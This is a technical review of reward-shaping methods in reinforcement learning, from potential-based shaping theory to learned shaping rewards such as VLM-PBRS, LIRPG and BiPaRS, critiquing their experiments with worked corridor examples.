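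"Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, HuRL, with SAC on five MuJoCo tasks, using 30 seeds. On a sparse version of Reacher, in which an arm has to reach a point, the heuristic was based on the distance to the target. HuRL learned the task much faster than plain SAC, which struggled. Potential-based shaping struggled too, and overall it did worse than no shaping. The paper attributes this partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of rewards. The researchers tuned SAC's learning rates and discount factor for each task, and then HuRL's schedule for λ, but they don't list the scale of the potential among the settings they tuned. The experiment therefore shows that a sensible potential can slow learning, though a well-scaled one might not have.

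### Ruling out parts of the maze

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies how shaping can also speed learning by reducing exploration. An agent that explores systematically without knowing where the goal is has to visit almost every state, but a good shaping function lets it skip whole regions.

Their starting point is UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus keeps its value estimates optimistic until it has enough data. UCBVI-Shaped also receives a shaping function Ṽ, a guess at the optimal values V*, and a factor β of at least 1 such that

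V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state

The guess Ṽ may be too low, but by no more than a known factor β. The algorithm uses Ṽ instead of the episode length to set the size of the bonus, and it caps each value estimate at βṼ(s).

The pruning comes from this ceiling. The theory covers undiscounted episodes of fixed length, but the discounted corridor shows the idea. Cell 5 has a true value of 0.656, and stepping left from it is worth 0.531. If Ṽ is exactly right and β is 1.2, the ceiling on stepping left is 0.638. The optimistic estimate for stepping right doesn't fall below 0.656, so the agent soon stops going left and stops visiting any state it can reach only that way. If β is 1.3, the ceiling is 0.691, which is above 0.656 and therefore too high to rule out stepping left.

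The main result limits the regret, here the total return lost over T episodes. Its leading term, without logarithmic factors, is

H × β × Ṽmax × √(S × A × T)

H is now the number of steps in an episode, Ṽmax the largest value of the shaping function, A the number of actions, and S the number of states that the shaping function can't rule out. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T. The comparable bound without shaping contains H² and counts every state. Because of the square root, ruling out half the states lowers the leading term by only 29%. Replacing one factor of H with βṼmax can lower it more if the achievable return is much smaller than the length of the episode.

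In the maze experiments, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, and much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The ceiling contributed more than the rescaled bonus. Very large values of β hurt most in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal. An extra procedure that chose β during training worked about as well as knowing β in advance, unless the shaping function was very inaccurate.

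However, Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by multiplying the optimal value function by random factors, and that function isn't available for a new task. The experiments show how much a roughly correct guess helps, but not how an algorithm could learn one efficiently enough.

### The effective horizon

PPO and DQN act more or less at random until something works instead of exploring systematically, so bounds for UCBVI are of little use in predicting their performance. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that predicts how such learners do in practice. They computed complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 deterministic environments, made from shortened Atari games, levels of the Procgen games and MiniGrid worlds.

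In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted randomly from then on. This is also true of the corridor, because a random walker reaches the goal sooner on average from cell 7 than from cell 6. Among the environments that PPO solved within five million steps, the share was 84%.

The researchers built an algorithm called GORP around this. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one with m episodes of random play, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, it needs

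T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ steps, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that works. If only one action sequence earns a reward, as in the corridor with resets and ten-step episodes, H is roughly T. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small and hardly depends on T.

It stays just as small when all those rewards arrive together at the end of the episode, because random play reaches the end anyway. The reward horizon, by contrast, would stretch to the whole episode. The two-legged walker shows that delay still hurts a real learner, but a late reward that most behaviour earns in part is much easier to learn from than one that almost no behaviour earns.

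To test what shaping does, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid worlds. The shaping rewarded getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They then compared the predicted change in the number of training steps with the change they observed:

| Prediction | Correlation, PPO | Median error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
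| Effective horizon | 0.48 | factor of 2.4 | 0.35 | factor of 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | factor of 2.1 | 0.70 | factor of 12 |
| No change | 0.00 | factor of 1.3 | 0.00 | factor of 1.9 |

The planning window is the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores every later reward, so it resembles the reward horizon. The paper's claim that the effective horizon "accurately captures" the effect of shaping seems too generous. The effective horizon has some success in ranking the effects for PPO, but the planning window ranks them better for DQN, and both predict the size of the effects less accurately than assuming that shaping changes nothing.

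The last row also shows that the effects were small. In half the PPO comparisons, shaping raised or lowered the number of steps by a factor of 1.3 or less. But the comparison includes only tasks that the learner solved both with and without shaping, so it leaves out tasks that the learner solved only with shaping or only without it.

### When the task reward is already informative

HalfCheetah already has a dense reward, so an extra reward can do little to shorten the agent's search. HuRL helped only slightly there, even with a heuristic learned from stored experience. On Swimmer, which also has a dense reward, the agent learned faster with HuRL but may have settled on a worse final policy.

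Yet Hopper and Humanoid also have dense rewards, and on both HuRL learned much faster than SAC, even though SAC had the same head start from imitating stored behaviour. A likely reason is that these bodies can fall over. A forward lunge earns an immediate reward but ends the episode a moment later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to the long-term return, while a heuristic trained on whole episodes accounts for the fall. On Hopper, performance dropped when λ was set above 0.98, close to the original task, which suggests that the shorter horizon was responsible for at least part of the gain. The benefit therefore depends on how well the immediate reward predicts the eventual return, which frequent rewards don't guarantee.

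### Distance rewards that trap the agent

Shaping rewards often pay the agent for getting closer to the goal, but the straight line to the goal may run through a wall. Suppose the corridor bends into a U, so that cell 0 is two cell widths from the goal in cell 10, with a wall between them. Each of the first four steps along the corridor increases the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, from 2 to about 4.5 in total. Following the corridor to the goal still has a higher shaped return than staying put, about 0.40 compared with 0. But an agent that has never reached the goal experiences only penalties for leaving cell 0.

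Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested PPO with a distance-based reward in *Keeping Your Distance*. In one task, a four-legged MuJoCo robot had to get around a U-shaped wall, and in the other, a point had to find its way through a two-dimensional maze. At the end of each episode, the agent received 1 for success or, if it failed, a penalty equal to its distance from the goal. In five runs on each task, it never reached the goal. On the U-shaped wall task, an agent trained with a curiosity bonus and no distance reward found a path in two of five runs.

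Since success earned the highest possible reward, the distance penalty didn't change which behaviour was best. The agent failed because every small change to its policy lowered its reward. An extra reward can therefore preserve the optimal policy and still slow learning.

An agent can fall into this trap even without a wall in its way. Trott and colleagues also had an agent switch pixels on a 13 × 13 grid to reproduce a target picture, measuring distance to the goal as the number of wrong pixels. Every correct switch reduced this distance, so a direct path always existed. But every pixel is off at the start, and if the target has, say, 20 pixels on, 149 of the 169 possible first switches make the picture worse. The agent soon learned not to switch anything. The reward correctly favored useful switches, but the agent made too many wrong ones at first to benefit from it. With a similar reward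 for building structures in Minecraft, the agent learned within roughly 1,000 episodes to stop placing blocks.

Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, adjusts the shaping reward to the agent's own behaviour. The agent makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal. Unless an attempt succeeds, its reward is

min(0, distance to where the other attempt ended − distance to the goal)

An attempt that ends 4 units from the goal and 1 unit from its sibling earns −3. If it ends 4 units from the goal but 5 from its sibling, it earns 0. So when both attempts get stuck in the same place, the agent can earn more by trying somewhere else. The algorithm also usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update, because that attempt shows where the trap is. It includes that attempt if it succeeded or if the two ended close together.

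With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs on both mazes and also learned the pixel task. But the method needs full episodes and control over the start and the goal. On the longest U-shaped mazes, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for "close together". The more misleading the distance was, the narrower the range of thresholds that worked.

### A shaping reward of the wrong size

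A shaping reward can point the right way and still fail because of its size. Laud and DeJong give a formula for how often a learner must try two options to tell which has the higher average. For 95% confidence, it is

n ≥ (1.645 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂))²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average returns and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. Suppose the corridor's task reward came with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every step. With a shaping reward of 0.1 per step, right and left differ by 0.2, and two tries of each are enough. With 0.0001 per step, the agent would need about 1.35 million. The smaller reward gives the same direction, but it vanishes in the noise.

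A reward of 100 per step causes the opposite problem. The shaping totals 1,000 on the way to a goal worth 1, so a 1% error in the agent's value estimate is ten times the task reward. This does no harm in the corridor, because the shaping and the task reward favor the same actions. With two goals of different value, the agent could hardly tell which one was better. The distance heuristic for sparse Reacher had a coefficient of 100, so moving 0.01 units closer changed the heuristic by 1, as much as the task's penalty for one step.

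Tuning the size of the extra reward by experiment uses up environment steps, as Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*. In *Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble*, they instead learn from several heuristics at several scales at once, all from the same stream of experience. This avoids separate tuning runs in the environment but takes more computation, because each combination of heuristic and scale needs its own value function.

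## Policy invariance and learned potential functions

A shaping reward that speeds up learning can also change which behaviour earns the most. Take the corridor with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1 for every step right, but no penalty for stepping left. Walking to cell 10 collects ten bonuses and the task reward, for a discounted return of about 1.9 from cell 0. Stepping back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever earns 0.1 on every other step, which comes to

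0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore never to finish. At the earlier γ of 0.9, the bonus was too small to cause this problem. At γ = 0.99, the designer would have to keep it below about 0.02.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent riding a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the shaping reward without reaching the goal. According to Bahrpeyma, this failure led Ng, Harada and Russell to look for shaping rewards that can't have this effect.

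### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a shaping reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any fixed, bounded potential function Φ. They called this property policy invariance.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

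The term for each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts in s₀. Because this amount is the same for every policy, it can't change which one is best.

In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number divided by 10. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.096, and the step back earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.103. With the second step discounted, one loop adds up to about −0.006. Repeating the loop forever adds up to −0.3, which is −Φ(3), the same amount that shaping contributes to any other path from cell 3.

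Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, although people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. If Φ is (cell − 10)/10, which runs from −1 to 0, the same loop earns about +0.014. An agent that repeats it forever collects 0.7 in total, as does one that walks to the goal, so the loop has no advantage.

The theorem also shows the converse, that no other reward based on transitions is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the task reward. Other forms can still be safe in a particular environment, as F = 0.1 × (s′ − s) is in the corridor. Researchers have since found broader classes of rewards that are safe under extra conditions, mainly to correct exploration bonuses.

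Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it can't widen the action gap the way F = 0.1 × (s′ − s) did in the corridor, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from the optimal value of every action in state s.

### Terminal states and changing potentials

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero. If the agent can influence where or when the episode ends, it can influence this term too. Grześ (2017) showed that the potential of a terminal state should therefore be zero.

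Suppose cell 5 of the corridor had a trapdoor that ends the episode with no task reward, and a badly learned potential gave the space below it a value of 2. Falling through would earn 0.99 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.48, while walking to the goal, where the potential is 1, would return only 1.41. With both terminal potentials set to zero, falling earns −0.5 and walking earns 0.46. A neural network generally won't output exactly zero at the end of an episode, so the programmer has to set the terminal potential to zero explicitly.

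A learned potential usually changes during training as well. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to this case, with Φₖ as the potential at step k:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Shaping adds the potential of s′ at the moment the agent arrives and subtracts that same value when the agent leaves. The terms then cancel as before. Suppose instead that shaping added 0.4 when the agent arrived in cell 4, but the algorithm raised the cell's potential to 0.6 before subtracting it on departure. The visit would then reduce the agent's total reward by an extra 0.2, although the task had not changed.

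Bahrpeyma notes that if a learned potential Φ depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the shaping reward for a given pair of states can change as the agent learns. The learning problem is then stationary only if the state is defined to include everything Φ depends on. He therefore cautions against treating policy invariance in that much larger process as a guarantee about the original task.

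### What a potential does for a learner

Wiewiora (2003) showed that for Q-learning with a table of values, a fixed potential has exactly the same effect as different starting values. One learner trains with shaping and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other trains without shaping and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. The error that drives the shaped learner's update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

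Moving the two potentials in the shaped learner's error into the value estimates gives the unshaped learner's error, with Q + Φ in place of Q. If both learners have the same experience, their tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also make the same choices, provided they choose by comparing actions within the state.

A potential therefore acts as a set of initial value estimates, which experience can overwrite. The equivalence doesn't carry over directly to deep reinforcement learning, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

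### Is a learned potential harmless?

These results suggest that an algorithm can use a partly wrong learned reward as a potential without changing the optimal policy. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko use this to justify cheap, error-prone models, arguing that bad labels only reduce the gain in learning speed. But Pape (2026) warns in *Yahtzee* that a carelessly learned potential could change the optimal policy.

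The argument requires that the shaping reward has exactly the potential form, that the training code preserves this form, and that shaping doesn't harm learning if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The first requirement is the easiest to meet, since a program can compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. But later processing can change the shaping reward so that it no longer has this form. If the code replaced negative shaping rewards with zero, the corridor agent would earn 0.096 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 and lose nothing for stepping back, so it could again profit by moving back and forth.

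Replay buffers are a more serious problem. DQN and SAC store past transitions and learn from them many times, so a buffer may hold rewards from several versions of the potential. Suppose retraining lowers the potential of cell 3 from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward for a step right stored before retraining subtracts 0.3 for leaving the cell, while the reward for a step left stored after it subtracts only 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the true advantage of stepping right is only 0.019, so the outdated entry makes left look better until the buffer discards it.

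Recomputing the stored rewards solves this only if the code updates both the arrival and departure terms. Bahrpeyma shows that updating only the arrival term breaks the cancellation. If both terms use the current potential, the agent faces a valid potential-based problem until the next update replaces it with another. Each of these problems has the same optimal policy as the original task, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a neural network will converge while its target keeps changing.

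Dynamic potential-based advice fails in a different way. This method accepts any reward that an adviser proposes and trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), until its differences reproduce that reward. Because Φ depends on the action, the shaping rewards no longer add up to the same amount for every action. In cell 7, stepping right is worth 0.980 and stepping left 0.961. If Φ is 0.1 for right and 0 for left, shaping lowers the value of right to 0.880, and the agent goes left. The agent recovers the correct order only if it adds Φ back when choosing an action.

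Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method can change the optimal policy, although it was presented as potential-based and policy-invariant. Once Φ(s, a) has converged, the shaping reward equals the adviser's reward on every step. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for stepping right therefore passes through unchanged and still causes the endless loop.

### The same optimum, but slower learning

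A potential can slow learning even when the code is correct. In HuRL's experiments on sparse Reacher, for example, a sensible potential did worse than no shaping.

This can happen in the corridor if the potential is doubled to Φ = cell/5, with zero at the goal. The step from cell 9 to the goal then earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while stepping from cell 9 to cell 8 and back loses only about 0.036. Looping forever loses 1.8 in total, so finishing is still optimal, but an agent that has tried each option only a few times sees a large penalty for finishing and a small one for delay. In Wiewiora's terms, the agent starts with an estimate of 1.8 for a goal worth 1 and has to unlearn it.

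According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, though the constant is irrelevant in theory. They also recommended keeping the potential bounded, with a maximum below the goal reward, so that the step into the goal still earns a positive shaped reward.

The two corridor potentials from the proof differ only by such a constant. With Φ = cell/10, the final step earns a shaped reward of 0.1. With Φ = (cell − 10)/10, it earns 1.1, and every earlier step earns 0.01 more. The policies rank in the same order under both potentials, but a learner whose estimates start at zero receives very different early signals. Raising the potential makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones, which encourages exploration, and lowering it does the opposite.

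Continuous tasks add another difficulty, which Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper also examined. The shaping reward for raising the potential by δ is

γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s)

If δ is small, the second term can outweigh the first. Suppose a robot raises its potential evenly from 0 to 0.9 over 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. From about halfway, every step forward earns a negative shaping reward. Standing still earns even less, so the shaping reward still ranks the two actions correctly, but its sign no longer indicates whether the robot is making progress.

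*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that trains agents under safety rules and switches to a backup policy when an action is too risky. In Colour Bomb Gridworld V2, automated potential-based shaping slightly destabilised learning, and the agent converged on a suboptimal result, while a different shaping reward based on cycles helped. A single gridworld is not enough to establish how common this problem is, but the result counts against the assumption that shaping is safe to add because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

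### Potentials from the agent's own value estimate

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested the optimal value function as a potential, but an agent that already had it wouldn't need shaping. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η × max Q(s, ·)

The method adds one setting, the scale η, and changes one line of DQN. The code computes both potentials just before each update, so the replay buffer never contains outdated shaping rewards.

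This potential contains no outside information. In the corridor, every estimate is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the shaping reward is also zero. Bootstrapped shaping can help spread the value of a reward the agent has found, but it does not guide the search for the first one.

For simple value learning, Adamczyk and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to changing two ordinary settings. The shaped error is

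r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η) × [r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

With η = 2, this is equivalent to ordinary learning with three times the learning rate and a third of the reward. The equivalence is only approximate for DQN, because a further term lowers the values of actions that look worse than the best one. This term keeps the differences between actions at their original size, while the smaller reward alone would shrink them to a third. Still, the near-equivalence leaves unclear how much of any gain a better learning rate would have produced.

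The main experiment trained DQN on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five seeds for each of seven scales from 0 to 10. For each game, the researchers compared the best non-zero scale with plain DQN:

- 21 games improved by more than 10%, five of them by more than 100%
- six games got worse
- the median human-normalised score rose from about 45% to 60%.

The game-by-game counts are probably too favourable to shaping. Each comparison picks the best of six settings on the same runs that it reports, and even if all six were equally good, the best would on average score about 1.3 standard errors above their true mean. Plain DQN had only one setting, so it got no such advantage. This bias also strengthens the evidence that shaping hurt in the six games that got worse even at their best scale. The aggregate result is stronger evidence than the counts, because a single scale of about 2 did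 best across all the games and performance fell at larger values. But every run used the same learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shaping from that of faster updates.

The proof of convergence doesn't cover these runs either. It requires the scale η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and the smallest positive scale on Atari was 100 times larger. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a 7 × 7 gridworld with γ = 0.8, a scale about three times the limit still converged and needed roughly 20% fewer updates than no shaping. But those updates were sweeps over a known model of the grid, so they don't measure sample efficiency.

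Adamczyk and colleagues also tested the method on Pendulum, a continuous control task, with 20 runs per setting. It improved on the baseline over a range of large scales but did worse with negative scales.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

A potential learned from a pretrained model can guide the agent before its first success. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the agent begins with unguided exploration and stores images of what happens. Every 4,000 steps, a vision-language model receives 20 random pairs of images and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer", and picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. A second network learns to score the preferred images higher. The method, VLM-PBRS, maps each score to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 0.9 and uses the result as the potential, with zero at terminal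 states. The factor of 0.9 follows the 2025 advice to keep the potential below the goal reward of 1.

Müller and Kudenko tested it with SAC on four Meta-World tasks and three in Franka Kitchen, with five runs each. They also tried adding the preference network's output directly to the task reward, as the earlier method RL-VLM-F does. To measure the labels' accuracy, they took 100 pictures per task from expert episodes and had the model compare every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first picture would be right 49.5% of the time.

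| Task | Correct labels | Used as a potential | Added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster than the hand-designed reward | Hindered learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | Better than task reward alone | Similar gain |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than task reward alone | Worse than task reward alone |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better than task reward alone | Worse than task reward alone |
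| Open microwave | 75.3% | Better than task reward alone | Similar gain |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Better than task reward alone | Hindered learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Better than task reward alone | Hindered learning |

The last two columns are the best evidence here for the potential form, since both methods learn from the same kind of labels and differ mainly in how they use them. When the network's output is used directly as a reward, the agent can collect it on every step by staying in a state that the network wrongly scores highly, whereas a potential rewards only changes in the output. A smaller weight on the direct reward might also have reduced the harm.

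The comparison with runs that used the task reward alone isolates the effect of shaping less well, because those runs kept up to a million transitions in the replay buffer, while VLM-PBRS kept 200,000.

Label accuracy doesn't explain the results across tasks either. Training converged quickly on the window task with 54.7% of labels correct, but was slower and less reliable on the microwave task with 75.3% correct. This may be because the kitchen tasks are harder. In Meta-World, the model also chose the second picture in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the pictures contained. Randomly ordering the pictures cancels much of this bias, which could be why even weak labels were useful.

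A more controlled test replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer with a chosen probability. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, learning sped up once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, runs tended to do worse early on than those using the task reward alone. But Müller and Kudenko also write that every shaped setting outperformed the task reward alone, including the one with no correct labels. Both statements can be true only if wrong labels hurt at first and help later.

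They suggest that even a misleading potential makes exploration more efficient. The constant in the potential may be a more specific explanation. Before the network has learned anything, its potential is around 0.45 everywhere, which lowers the agent's reward by about 0.0045 per step and makes untried actions look better by comparison. A run with a constant potential would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

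VLM-PBRS's claim to policy invariance is weakest in its handling of the replay buffer. The method recomputes all stored shaping rewards after each update of the potential, and the paper relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials to guarantee invariance. Bahrpeyma's analysis, which doesn't single out this method, implies that the theorem doesn't apply to recomputed rewards. The original theorem, for fixed potentials, does apply between updates. But the potential changes about 250 times in a run of a million steps, and after each change the agent's value estimates still reflect the old potential. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that these frequent changes may hinder convergence, and suggest designing agents that allow for them.

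## Shaping rewards optimised for the task score

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the shaping reward is useful. The methods in this section mostly prioritise usefulness over preserving the optimal policy. They let the shaping reward take almost any form and adjust it to raise the task score. This is appealing because the agent is also evaluated on that score, so training should correct a harmful shaping reward.

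### The optimal reward framework

In 2010, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg proposed separating the reward that defines a task from the reward an agent learns from. *The pursuit of happiness*, which uses their framework to study habituation, calls these the objective and the subjective reward. The optimal reward is the subjective reward that leads a particular agent, in a particular environment, to collect the most objective reward. It depends on the agent because every real agent has limited memory, computation and experience.

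In the corridor, whether the bonus helps depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1 for each step right, an agent that plans perfectly never finishes, because looping earns more. An agent that can plan only two steps ahead finishes by the shortest path. On the task reward alone, every two-step plan from cells 0 to 7 earns zero, so this agent moves at random there. With the bonus, two steps right look best in all of those cells, so it walks to cell 9. It then finishes, because finishing earns 1.1 and stepping left and back earns only 0.099.

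For this reason the framework doesn't require policy invariance. It allows a shaping reward to change the optimal policy if the agent would never have found the original one.

Finding the optimal reward is a bi-level problem. If η stands for the parameters of the shaping reward and θ for those of the policy, the task is to

choose η to maximise J_task(θ(η)), where θ(η) is the policy learned on r + F_η

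J_task is the expected return under the task reward. The inner loop trains the policy on the shaped reward, and the outer loop changes η to raise J_task.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* defines the inner loop as finding the best possible policy for the shaped reward. A learner that could always do this would not need shaping, because it would already reach the highest task return without it. The outer loop can therefore improve the task return only when the learner is imperfect.

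The simplest outer loop tries many values of η and trains an agent with each. *The pursuit of happiness* does this with a grid search, and the 2010 work also searched exhaustively. This is feasible for two or three parameters, but ten parameters with ten values each would require ten billion training runs. Sorg and colleagues replaced the search with a gradient method, but it worked only for agents that plan with a model of the environment. Guo and colleagues extended it to Atari in 2016, still for a planning agent.

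### How LIRPG computes its gradient

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) derives a gradient for agents that learn from experience. Its method, LIRPG, uses one network for the policy and another for the shaping reward, which the paper calls an intrinsic reward. Both networks learn throughout training.

The agent first updates its policy in the usual way. After taking action a in state s, it makes that action more likely in proportion to the shaped return that followed:

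θ′ = θ + α × G_shaped × ∇θ log πθ(a|s)

Here πθ(a|s) is the probability of the action, α is the step size, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to θ. The algorithm then works out how a small change in η would have altered the task return of the new policy. Since η affects the task return only through θ′, the chain rule gives

∇η J_task = ∇θ′ J_task × ∇η θ′

The factor ∇η θ′ follows from the policy update. Neither the old parameters θ nor the task reward depends on η, so both drop out and only the shaping part of the return remains:

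∇η θ′ = α × w × (∇η F(sₜ, aₜ) + γ∇η F(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + …) × ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ)

where w is the weight on the shaping reward. The other factor, ∇θ′ J_task, is an ordinary policy gradient on the task reward, but for the new policy. Measuring it directly would take a second episode. To avoid that, LIRPG reuses the first episode and corrects for the change in policy:

∇θ′ J_task ≈ G_task × ∇θ′ πθ′(a|s) / πθ(a|s)

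The algorithm multiplies the two factors and moves η by β times the result, where β is a second step size. In effect, it raises the shaping reward for a step if taking the actions that led to that step more often would raise the task return.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a good action, with a task reward of 1, and a bad one with a task reward of 0. It picks the good action with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), starting at θ = 0, so the probability is 50%. Let b be the bonus on the good action, also starting at 0, and let α and w be 1. The expected shaped return is σ(θ)(1 + b), and σ has a slope of 0.25 at zero, so

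θ′ = 0.25 × (1 + b)

With b = 0, the update gives θ′ = 0.25, which raises the probability of the good action to 56%. Raising b would increase θ′ at a rate of 0.25. The task return in turn increases with θ′ at a rate of σ(0.25) × (1 − σ(0.25)) ≈ 0.246. The gradient for the bonus is therefore

0.246 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

By the same calculation, the gradient for a bonus on the bad action is about −0.06. If β is also 1, the shaped rewards of the two actions now differ by 1.12 instead of 1, which makes the next policy update 12% larger.

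In this example, the learned bonus contains no new information about the task. It only makes the agent learn faster in a direction the task reward already indicated, much as a larger step size would. In longer tasks, LIRPG can also move reward to earlier steps. But in both sets of experiments the researchers kept the policy learner at its default settings, so some of the improvement may come from larger effective updates.

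### LIRPG on Atari and delayed MuJoCo

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. They chose games on which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement, which excluded games like Montezuma's Revenge. LIRPG beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine.

LIRPG's wins on all 15 games are weaker evidence than they appear. For each game, the researchers tried six values of the shaping weight and four of another setting and reported the best result, while plain A2C had one setting. If LIRPG had no effect and all 24 combinations were as good as the baseline, one of them would have the highest average 24 times out of 25, and LIRPG would win all 15 games with a probability of 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 54%. The nine larger improvements are harder to attribute to chance, although averages over five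 runs can easily vary by 10% on some games.

The only hand-designed shaping in the comparison was a constant bonus for every step the agent survived. The researchers tuned its size on two games and then used 0.01 for all 15. LIRPG did better than the survival bonus on 13 games and worse on Space Invaders and Asterix. A designer who knew the games could surely have written a better shaping reward than a constant, so the experiment doesn't show how LIRPG compares with careful hand-designed shaping.

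In the five games shown in the main analysis, the learned reward for most actions varied considerably from state to state, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

The MuJoCo experiment is more convincing because the researchers didn't tune LIRPG separately for each task. They withheld the reward of five locomotion tasks for 20 steps at a time and trained PPO for a million steps, with ten runs per method. LIRPG clearly improved on plain PPO in Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid but did worse in Ant. The survival bonus, this time set to the best of four sizes for each task, roughly matched LIRPG on HalfCheetah and did worse on the other four tasks.

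Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the learned reward alone (reward replacement). Compared with training on the combined reward, performance was similar on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The agent could therefore learn to run using only the learned reward, although the network that produced this reward was still trained on the task reward.

The scaling probably helps explain why the agent lost so little. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 0.01, while the learned reward could reach 1 on every step. A delayed task reward of 100 therefore counted for 1, but the learned reward could add up to 20 over the same 20 steps. The learned reward may already have dominated the task reward when the agent trained on both.

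### Learning how far to trust a given reward

LIRPG builds its shaping reward from nothing. BiPaRS, the method in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, instead starts from a hand-designed shaping reward f and learns a weight for each state and action:

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

The outer loop adjusts the weights z to raise the task return, and the paper tests three ways of estimating the gradient. Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the algorithm can calculate how the actions respond to them. Meta-gradient learning differentiates through one policy update, as LIRPG does. The incremental version also includes the weights' effect on earlier updates.

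The first test was Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and zero otherwise. In the basic version, f paid 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's tilt. In another, f was harmful and took away 0.1 for exactly that. In a third, f was random, between −1 and 1. The researchers trained PPO 20 times per method. With discrete actions, plain PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and the shaping methods did as follows:

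| Shaping reward supplied | Added as it was | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Almost 200 steps | Almost 200 steps |
| Harmful | Stayed low | Above plain PPO for both meta-gradient versions |
| Random | Worse than with learned weights | At most 150 steps |

When the shaping reward was good, learning the weights brought little or no benefit over adding the reward directly. The method's main advantage is protection against a bad reward. In the harmful test, the weights became negative, which made the reward helpful. This test is easy, though, because the harmful reward is the helpful one with its sign reversed, so the algorithm only has to learn to flip the sign. Even so, some versions did better than others, and explicit mapping reached only about 130 steps with continuous actions.

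The random reward contains no such hidden information. With discrete actions, all three versions did better than adding the reward directly but worse than PPO with no shaping. The outer loop could have set every weight to zero, but it didn't find that solution within 1.2 million steps.

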